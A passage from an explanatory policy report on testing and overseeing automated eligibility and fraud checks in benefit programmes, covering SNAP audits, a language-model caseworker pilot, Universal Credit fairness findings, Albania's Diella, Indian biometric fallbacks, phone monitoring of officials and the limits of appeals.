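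The same audits could support a much better test. In fiscal 2023 reviewers examined 45,467 cases in depth, reinterviewing recipients and checking their circumstances against the rules. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that this work costs $100 million a year. It produces almost 900 carefully checked cases per state. A state could run its tool on the original paperwork for those cases, without showing it the auditors' findings, and count how many real errors it caught and how many sound cases it flagged. If the tool wrongly flagged 10 per cent of sound cases, a test on 750 of them would measure a rate of roughly 8 to 12 per cent. Running the tool on the separate sample of refused cases would show whether it could also find people whom the state had wrongly turned away.

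Measurement matters even more for *language models*, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because their answers can be fluent but wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Code for America, a non-profit that builds technology for government, announced a SNAP pilot in the spring. According to Government Executive (2026), a caseworker can ask the tool how a change in a client's income or a new federal policy affects the client's benefits. It replies in plain language, cites its sources and suggests next steps, but it doesn't decide whether the client is eligible.

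This is a sensible place to start. The rules are changing quickly, and a caseworker who can check the cited source is better placed than one who gets only a score. But good evidence on how accurately language models judge eligibility is still scarce, and an advisory tool can also do harm. If its answer wrongly rules out SNAP for a student, the caseworker may repeat the mistake to every student who asks, and those who don't apply as a result will have no refusal to appeal.

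A useful trial would randomly give some caseworkers the tool and others only the manual, then ask both groups questions whose answers experts had already agreed on. It would also have to report results separately for the questions the tool got wrong, to show whether caseworkers noticed the errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems that scan applications "untested". That may be a little harsh, since vendors and states have presumably done some testing in private, but claimants can't rely on unpublished tests.

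### Britain's models for Universal Credit

Unlike the American states, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has checked whether a model treats some groups of claimants worse than others. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay later. The department uses machine learning to pick out requests for advances that look like past frauds, and an official then decides what to do.

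The department analysed this model for fairness in February 2024 and found a statistically significant disparity in outcomes. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported the findings that December. The model had wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others, depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It judged it reasonable to keep using the model, partly because a person made the final decision.

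Suppose the model flags 100 claims from people under 30, of which 40 turn out to be wrong, and 100 from people over 55, of which 20 do. The older group then gets 80 needless investigations, compared with 60 for the younger group. This can happen without any official being prejudiced, perhaps because older claimants more often have unusual living arrangements that resemble those in past fraud cases. Even if the final decision is right in all 200 cases, 140 honest people have had to prove themselves while they waited for money.

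The department has also been running a live test of a model that helps to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. During a live test, officials can also review some claims picked at random, which is impossible once a model chooses all the cases. Without a random sample, they learn only about the kinds of claim that the model already flags. If it never flags a certain kind of false claim, nobody will find out, and if it flags too many disabled claimants, the records will gradually show a disproportionate share of errors by disabled claimants because officials checked more of their claims.

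### What a fingerprint reader can't do

A fingerprint check at a ration shop doesn't include the fact that a woman has come every month for thirty years. South Africa's bank check likewise didn't distinguish gifts from wages.

A language model can read the message that came with a brother's gift, the pharmacy receipt and the law's definition of income together. It could notice that a student earned all her wages after her benefit had ended, or that someone who missed an interview was in hospital that week. Officials used to do this when they had the time and inclination, but claimants lost that help when computers replaced them. A language model could restore it for millions of people at once, which no earlier technology in these cases could do.

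The drawback is that one model serves every office, so its errors can exclude people as systematically as a bad rule does. If ten of a state's 300 caseworkers misunderstand how to treat tips, about 3 per cent of waiters get the wrong amount, whereas a model that handles tips wrongly gets the amount wrong for every waiter. The mistake is also harder to spot than Australia's averaging was, because the model has no written rule about tips that anyone can read.

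Risk scoring also shifts power over outcomes to whoever chooses the score above which a caseworker investigates. Lowering that threshold might double the number of families who get a letter, with no change in the law and no public announcement. Somebody also decides whether the score should target the number of errors or their dollar value. Knezek told the senators that one- and two-person households make the largest number of errors, while the largest errors in dollars come from bigger households. Switching the target from number to dollar value would therefore shift investigations from people living alone to families with children.

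Both choices are defensible, but they are policy choices. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused in the Michigan unemployment scandal, told States Newsroom that private companies are now "basically writing regulations". The designers at the Dutch student-grant agency were already doing something similar. With a language model, adding a sentence to its instructions may amount to writing a new regulation.

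### Diella

Officials might make these choices badly or to protect the budget, but someone in the same position could also use them to steal. A ration dealer can rob one village, while a person who can quietly change the criteria for awarding contracts can affect every contract the system handles.

Suppose two firms bid to build a road, and a computer scores both from 0 to 100 on price and experience. The first firm gets 90 for price and 60 for experience. The second gets 70 and 95. If price carries 70 per cent of the weight, the first firm wins by 81 points to 77.5. If both count equally, the second wins by 82.5 to 75. The computer applies the criteria correctly in both cases, so an auditor who checks its sums will find nothing wrong. Corrupt officials can also tilt the weights when people do the scoring, but then an evaluator may notice and object.

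Albania's National Agency for Information Society built a chatbot called Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it the rank of minister (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the appointment in September 2025. He said that decisions about public tenders would gradually move from ministries to Diella, and that this would make tenders free of corruption.

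It is still unclear what Diella decides, or whether it has ever chosen the winner of a tender. Its title, minister for procurement, could describe a system that drafts tender documents, one that checks bids for missing forms or one that picks the winner, and these would need very different safeguards.

A year later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency that built Diella. In Albania, Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* reported findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that prosecutors had opened a major investigation into the agency. According to the headline of 24 ore's *OCCRP*, the suspicions include cooperation with a criminal group.

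Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. Prosecutors have yet to prove that, and an investigation of the agency is not evidence that anybody tampered with the chatbot. Diella may have been a publicity exercise run by an agency with unrelated problems.

But the investigation does expose a weakness in Rama's argument that software can't take a bribe. The people who write its instructions, choose its data and hold its passwords can still be bribed, and in Albania they worked for an agency that also awarded contracts. If the allegations are true, handing tenders to Diella would have moved control of the decisions from officials in many ministries to people who were already rigging tenders. Prosecutors can question an official who picked the wrong firm, but to investigate a choice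 made by Diella they would need a record of every change to its instructions, kept by somebody outside the agency.

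## Catching wrongful exclusion: fallbacks, phone calls and human review

Every automated check refuses some people it should have accepted. To limit the harm, a government needs a way to pay those people anyway and a way to identify them, since most never complain. Southern India has tried both, with staff who can override a failed fingerprint check and callers who ask people whether their money arrived. Many governments also rely on officials to correct the computer's mistakes, but experiments suggest this works less well than they assume.

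### Krishna district's village officer

Krishna, a district of 4.5 million people in Andhra Pradesh, had such a good reputation for digital government that foreign delegations came to see it. In *Digital Governance*, Aadil, Gelb and colleagues (2019) surveyed 562 households there in June and July 2018 to find out whether it deserved that reputation. The households were mostly rural, and many were elderly.

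Ration customers had to pass an Aadhaar check, as in Jharkhand, but there were fallbacks if their fingerprint failed. Some machines could scan the customer's iris instead. If that failed too, the Village Revenue Officer, a local government official, could approve the ration with their own fingerprint. Bedridden people could nominate someone to collect for them. The state had dropped one-time passwords, which had also failed as a fallback in Jharkhand.

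Nearly 9 per cent of respondents said that fingerprint checks often failed altogether, so the fallbacks were needed. But only 12 households, or 2 per cent, said that they had gone without rations because of a failed check at any time in the previous year. Seven of them went to the revenue officer, three to the elected village head and two to the district supply officer, and ten got the problem solved within a week.

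That is a much better result than Jharkhand's, where the checks raised the share of people getting nothing by 2.4 percentage points in a single month. The comparison is loose, because Krishna had no comparison group and people had to remember a whole year. Krishna is also the richest district in its state. Two per cent is still about 24,000 families a year, if the rate held for all 1.13 million ration cards in the district.

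The larger gap in the evidence is that the survey covered only households that still had the right to collect rations. When Andhra Pradesh linked its ration cards to Aadhaar, about 392,000 names came off the cards in Krishna, 11 per cent of the total. Many must have been duplicates, or people who had died or moved to another household. Aadil and colleagues count all of these removals as savings, but their survey could not have found a family that had lost its card by mistake. The study therefore provides good evidence about failed fingerprint checks but almost none about deleted cards, which did much of the harm in Jharkhand.

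Dealers didn't always use the fallbacks. Three-quarters of respondents said that after a failed check a dealer might tell them to come back another day or send a relative, while only 21 per cent mentioned the revenue officer. Another 21 per cent mentioned iris scans, but the state only finished supplying the scanners in August, after the survey. A dealer loses nothing by sending a customer home. Households that depended on the rations for most of their food reported the most trouble with the checks, although 59 per cent of them still preferred the new system to the old.

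The state's own figure was far lower. In March 2018 its civil supplies minister told legislators that 40,000 to 50,000 ration recipients were having problems with fingerprint and iris checks (The Hans India, 2018). That is at most about one in 700 of the people on the state's ration cards. The minister was probably counting only people for whom no method worked.

*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* attributes about 92 per cent of failed checks to biometric mismatches, which better internet connections would not have prevented. The error codes don't distinguish a dirty scanner from a worn finger, so officials can't tell from the records whether a scanner needs cleaning or a person needs a permanent exemption.

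Customers could also collect from any ration shop in the state, and 12 per cent of respondents had done so. Two-thirds of them wanted a dealer who gave better service, such as the full weight of grain. This choice gives dishonest dealers less power over their customers, but a woman whose fingerprints fail at every shop still needs an official to vouch for her.

### The notification of October 2026

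India's government has promised such alternatives in its national rules for years. On 14 October 2026 the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued another version for its own schemes. According to the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026), when a biometric check fails, officials must immediately look at other documents and may not refuse anyone just because of a machine error. People without an Aadhaar number can enrol with a voter card, ration card, tax card, driving licence or bank passbook.

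The ministry also promised to train staff and investigate complaints promptly. Amar Ujala (2026), another Hindi newspaper, also reported that the ministry emphasized keeping eligible people from losing their benefits.

Rules like these did not prevent exclusion in Jharkhand. Krishna also gave a particular person, known to most pensioners, the job of approving the payment. When Aadil and colleagues asked pensioners what they would do if their fingerprints failed, 80 per cent said they would go to the revenue officer. All nine who had missed a pension payment for this reason had done so.

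A complaints procedure is a weak substitute because people have to know it exists. Even in Krishna, few people had heard of the free complaints line, according to *Digital Governance* (Gelb, Mukherjee and Navis, 2018), an earlier summary of the same research. The new notification will help most where an office puts somebody in charge of failed checks, but nobody has yet published evidence of how many offices have done so.

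### How an override lets theft back in

An official who can approve payments with his own fingerprint can also approve one to someone who has died and keep the money. The paper rosters in the Smartcard rollout had the same weakness. In Krishna, some of the revenue officers' transactions looked suspicious, so the administration began to monitor failed checks closely and to test face recognition as a replacement for the officers' judgment.

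Neighbouring Telangana shows what happens without good records. Post offices there made 77.9 million pension payments from April 2018 to March 2021, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*. In 3.1 million of them (4 per cent), worth Rs 6.5 billion, a village secretary or municipal bill collector had used their own fingerprint in place of the pensioner's.

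The rules allowed this only in rare cases, such as for bedridden people, and a senior official was supposed to approve each one. The person who collected the money was also supposed to sign a paper register. Most of the offices the auditors visited kept no register. In some of the others, one person had signed for several pensioners, or office staff had signed instead.

In one subdistrict, someone had used a village secretary's fingerprint to draw a dead pensioner's money for ten months. The secretary was also responsible for reporting pensioners' deaths, so he could keep a dead woman on the roll and collect her pension. The auditors found four similar cases elsewhere. The sums came to only about Rs 37,000 in all, but without the registers nobody can say how much more there was.

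The auditors also thought the repeated overrides were unjustified for 21,536 people whose fingerprints had failed in at least 7 of the 36 months, none of whom received a pension for old age or disability. That may be too harsh, because the scheme also pays weavers, toddy tappers and women who roll cigarettes, whose work can wear down their fingertips. The log would show the same repeated failures whether these people's fingerprints kept failing or an official was stealing from their accounts, and only a visit or a phone call can establish which happened.

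Suppose a village secretary serves 200 pensioners and 18 of them need an override every month, which matches Telangana's 9 per cent failure rate in March 2021. Two of the 18 are dead. The total looks normal, so comparing villages won't expose the theft. But if an auditor picks five of the 18 names at random and asks to meet them, the chance of missing both dead pensioners is 13/18 × 12/17, or 51 per cent. If the auditor draws a new sample every month, the chance of missing both for six months in a row is 0.51⁶, or less than 2 per cent.

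This costs little, and the 16 living pensioners keep their money. But it requires a log of who approved each override and for whom, kept by someone other than the approvers. In Telangana, an outside company held the detailed records of the post office payments, and the auditors asked for them but did not get them.

### Calling farmers to ask whether the money came

A log of overrides leaves out people who never got an override. To find people who got nothing, a government can phone some of the people on its list of those entitled to a benefit. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) tested this on a very large scale in Telangana in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*.

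In May 2018 the state began giving its landowning farmers Rs 4,000 an acre to buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. It printed cheques worth $0.9 billion for 5.7 million farmers. Agricultural officers, each responsible for roughly 10,000 farmers, handed them out at a single meeting in each village. A farmer who missed the meeting had to collect the cheque from a subdistrict office and get signatures from two officials, who might not be there.

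A lottery picked 122 of the 498 officers. Before the first cheques went out, the state's commissioner of agriculture told them by video conference that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers. It would ask whether the cheque had come, when, and whether anybody had demanded a bribe. The officers and their superiors would then get a report ranking the officers' performance. The state attached no bonus or penalty to the ranking.

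The researchers measured the result using the banks' records of which cheques farmers had cashed, rather than the calls. The records covered everybody, including farmers without phones.

| Cheques cashed | Officers not told of any calls | Officers told that callers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the monsoon arrived | 69 per cent | 71.4 per cent |
| By late September | 83 per cent | 84.3 per cent |
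| By late September, quarter of farmers with the least land | 68 per cent | 70.2 per cent |

The share of farmers who never got their money fell by 1.3 percentage points from 17 per cent, a 7.8 per cent reduction that meant 17,771 more farmers were paid. The evidence for the effect on punctual payment is very strong. The evidence for the effect on the number eventually paid is reasonably strong, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 27.

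The improvement was small, but the calls were cheap. The state paid about $36,000 for the calls in these areas and farmers received roughly $1 million more, so each extra dollar delivered cost 3.6 cents. Mexico's Progresa, a well-run cash programme, spent 8.9 cents on administration for each dollar it paid.

The officers seem to have worked harder because they knew someone would check. The gap opened within weeks of the announcement, and the reports arrived only in July, when farmers had already cashed 95 per cent of the cheques they would ever cash. The calls didn't work by reminding farmers to go to the bank, as farmers the call centre had picked were no more likely to cash their cheques than others. The effect might have been larger if more officers had known about the monitoring. In a survey of the chosen officers, only 28 per cent were sure that their area was being monitored, and 35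 per cent thought it wasn't.

The trial lasted one season, in a well-administered state and in a scheme with very little bribery. Over a longer period, officers might learn to coach farmers, or stop worrying once they saw that a poor ranking had no consequences. The rankings were also rough. In 31 per cent of pairs of officers, the better officer according to the calls was not the better one according to the bank records, mostly because the call centre had spoken to so few farmers for each officer. Muralidharan and colleagues think the calls are good enough for deciding which officers to push to do better, but not for suspending or promoting anyone.

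### People missing from the transaction records

In Telangana the government could have found the unpaid farmers without phoning anyone, because an uncashed cheque appears in the bank's records. Most benefits leave no such record of who went without. Suppose a ration shop serves 1,000 families and its machine recorded 850 sales last month. The records don't show whether the other 150 families were away, had died or left without food after a failed scan, or how many of the 850 got a full ration.

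A caller who picks 100 names at random from the list of 1,000 can ask about both. If five say that the dealer turned them away, the best estimate is that the dealer turned away 50 families in the village. The true number could be from about 15 to 115, so a government would want to pool answers from many shops before drawing conclusions about the system. It could still help the five families the same day.

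Who is on the call list matters more than how many calls are made. Andhra Pradesh's own system automatically calls people to ask them to rate a service they have used, and one of 2,000 operators takes over if they are unhappy. Aadil and colleagues describe it as well ahead of other states' systems. But these calls can't reach people who never received the service. The state partly covers this gap by following up failed transactions. In one case, officials contacted a dealer within minutes of a failed fingerprint check and told him to call the customer back.

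Phone calls also miss many people. Only 61 per cent of Telangana's farmers had a number on the register, and the call centre completed interviews with 48 per cent of the farmers it tried. Where nobody was monitoring the officers, 90 per cent of farmers with a listed phone cashed their cheques, compared with 72 per cent of the others, so calls alone would have made the scheme look better than it was. Officers did not neglect farmers without a listed phone, whose outcomes improved about as much as the rest, as far as the data can show.

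In their 2022 review, Muralidharan and colleagues recommended that India measure recipients' experiences in this way, quickly enough to correct exclusion while it is happening. A government could also visit a sample of the people without phones and call people it has recently removed from the list, who would have been the group to call in Jharkhand.

### When officials overrule the computer

Governments that use algorithms usually promise that a person makes the final decision. How well this protects people depends on how well officials spot the computer's mistakes, and the best studies of that come from courts and child protection, not benefit offices.

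One fear is *automation bias*, the habit of following a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on it in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the experiments with ordinary citizens, however, people followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare-benefit investigations had made them wary.

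These cases were hypothetical. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found more encouraging results with real ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline saw a computer's risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody told the staff. They were still less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

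Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied US bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

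Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found a different result in a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in Wisconsin. Showing the score to a judge did not make bail decisions more accurate, but leaving the decision to the algorithm would have made them worse. The two studies used different algorithms and measured errors differently, so neither settles whether people should generally make the final decision.

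The information the good reviewers had may explain much of the difference. The hotline staff had heard the caller, while the algorithm had only the county's records. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the best judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic details of a case. A benefits official who sees only a risk score and the database that produced it has no other information to check the score against. Michigan's fraud investigators were in roughly that position when they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. An official who phones the claimant has a much better chance of catching a mistake.

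A government could test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. The test would need to include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments, because a reviewer who is excellent at catching wrongful payments could still miss every wrongful refusal.

### The mistakes that nobody appeals

Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the cases they see. In many systems, these are claims that the computer flags and refusals that somebody appeals, so nobody reviews the case of a woman who believes her refusal and doesn't appeal.

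Complaints greatly understated the problems in India's ration system. The system serves hundreds of millions of people and, by one estimate, about a third of its grain was not reaching the people it was meant for, but the authorities registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016, as Muralidharan and colleagues point out in the paper on the phone trial.

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims in a year and 10 per cent of the refusals are wrong. If 5 per cent of the wrongly refused people appeal, and the tribunal decides all their cases correctly, it will find 500 of the 10,000 errors.

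| | Wrongful refusals found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 500 of 10,000 | 0.5 per cent of all refusals |
| Random audit of 1,000 refusals | about 100 | about 10 per cent |

The agency finds five times as many wrongly refused people through appeals as through the audit, but counting only successful appeals makes its error rate look twenty times lower than it is. The audit's estimate would usually fall between 8 and 12 per cent of refusals, or 8,000 to 12,000 people. At an hour per case, the audit would take one person about six months.

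The auditors have to contact the claimants and look for new evidence, which South Africa's appeals did not allow.

The hundred errors are more useful if the auditors record what caused them. If 60 of them came from one out-of-date list of employees, that list probably caused about 6,000 wrongful refusals across the year. An agency that had used the list to refuse 12,000 people could then reopen all 12,000 cases and find those 6,000 without waiting for anyone to appeal.

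A sample of 1,000 is still too small to measure error rates reliably in small groups. If 3 per cent of the refusals went to widows living alone, the audit would include only about 30 of them. If 12 of those were wrong, the true error rate for widows living alone could be anywhere from about 23 to 59 per cent. An agency with reason to worry about a particular group, such as people with worn fingerprints or irregular wages, should draw extra cases from it.
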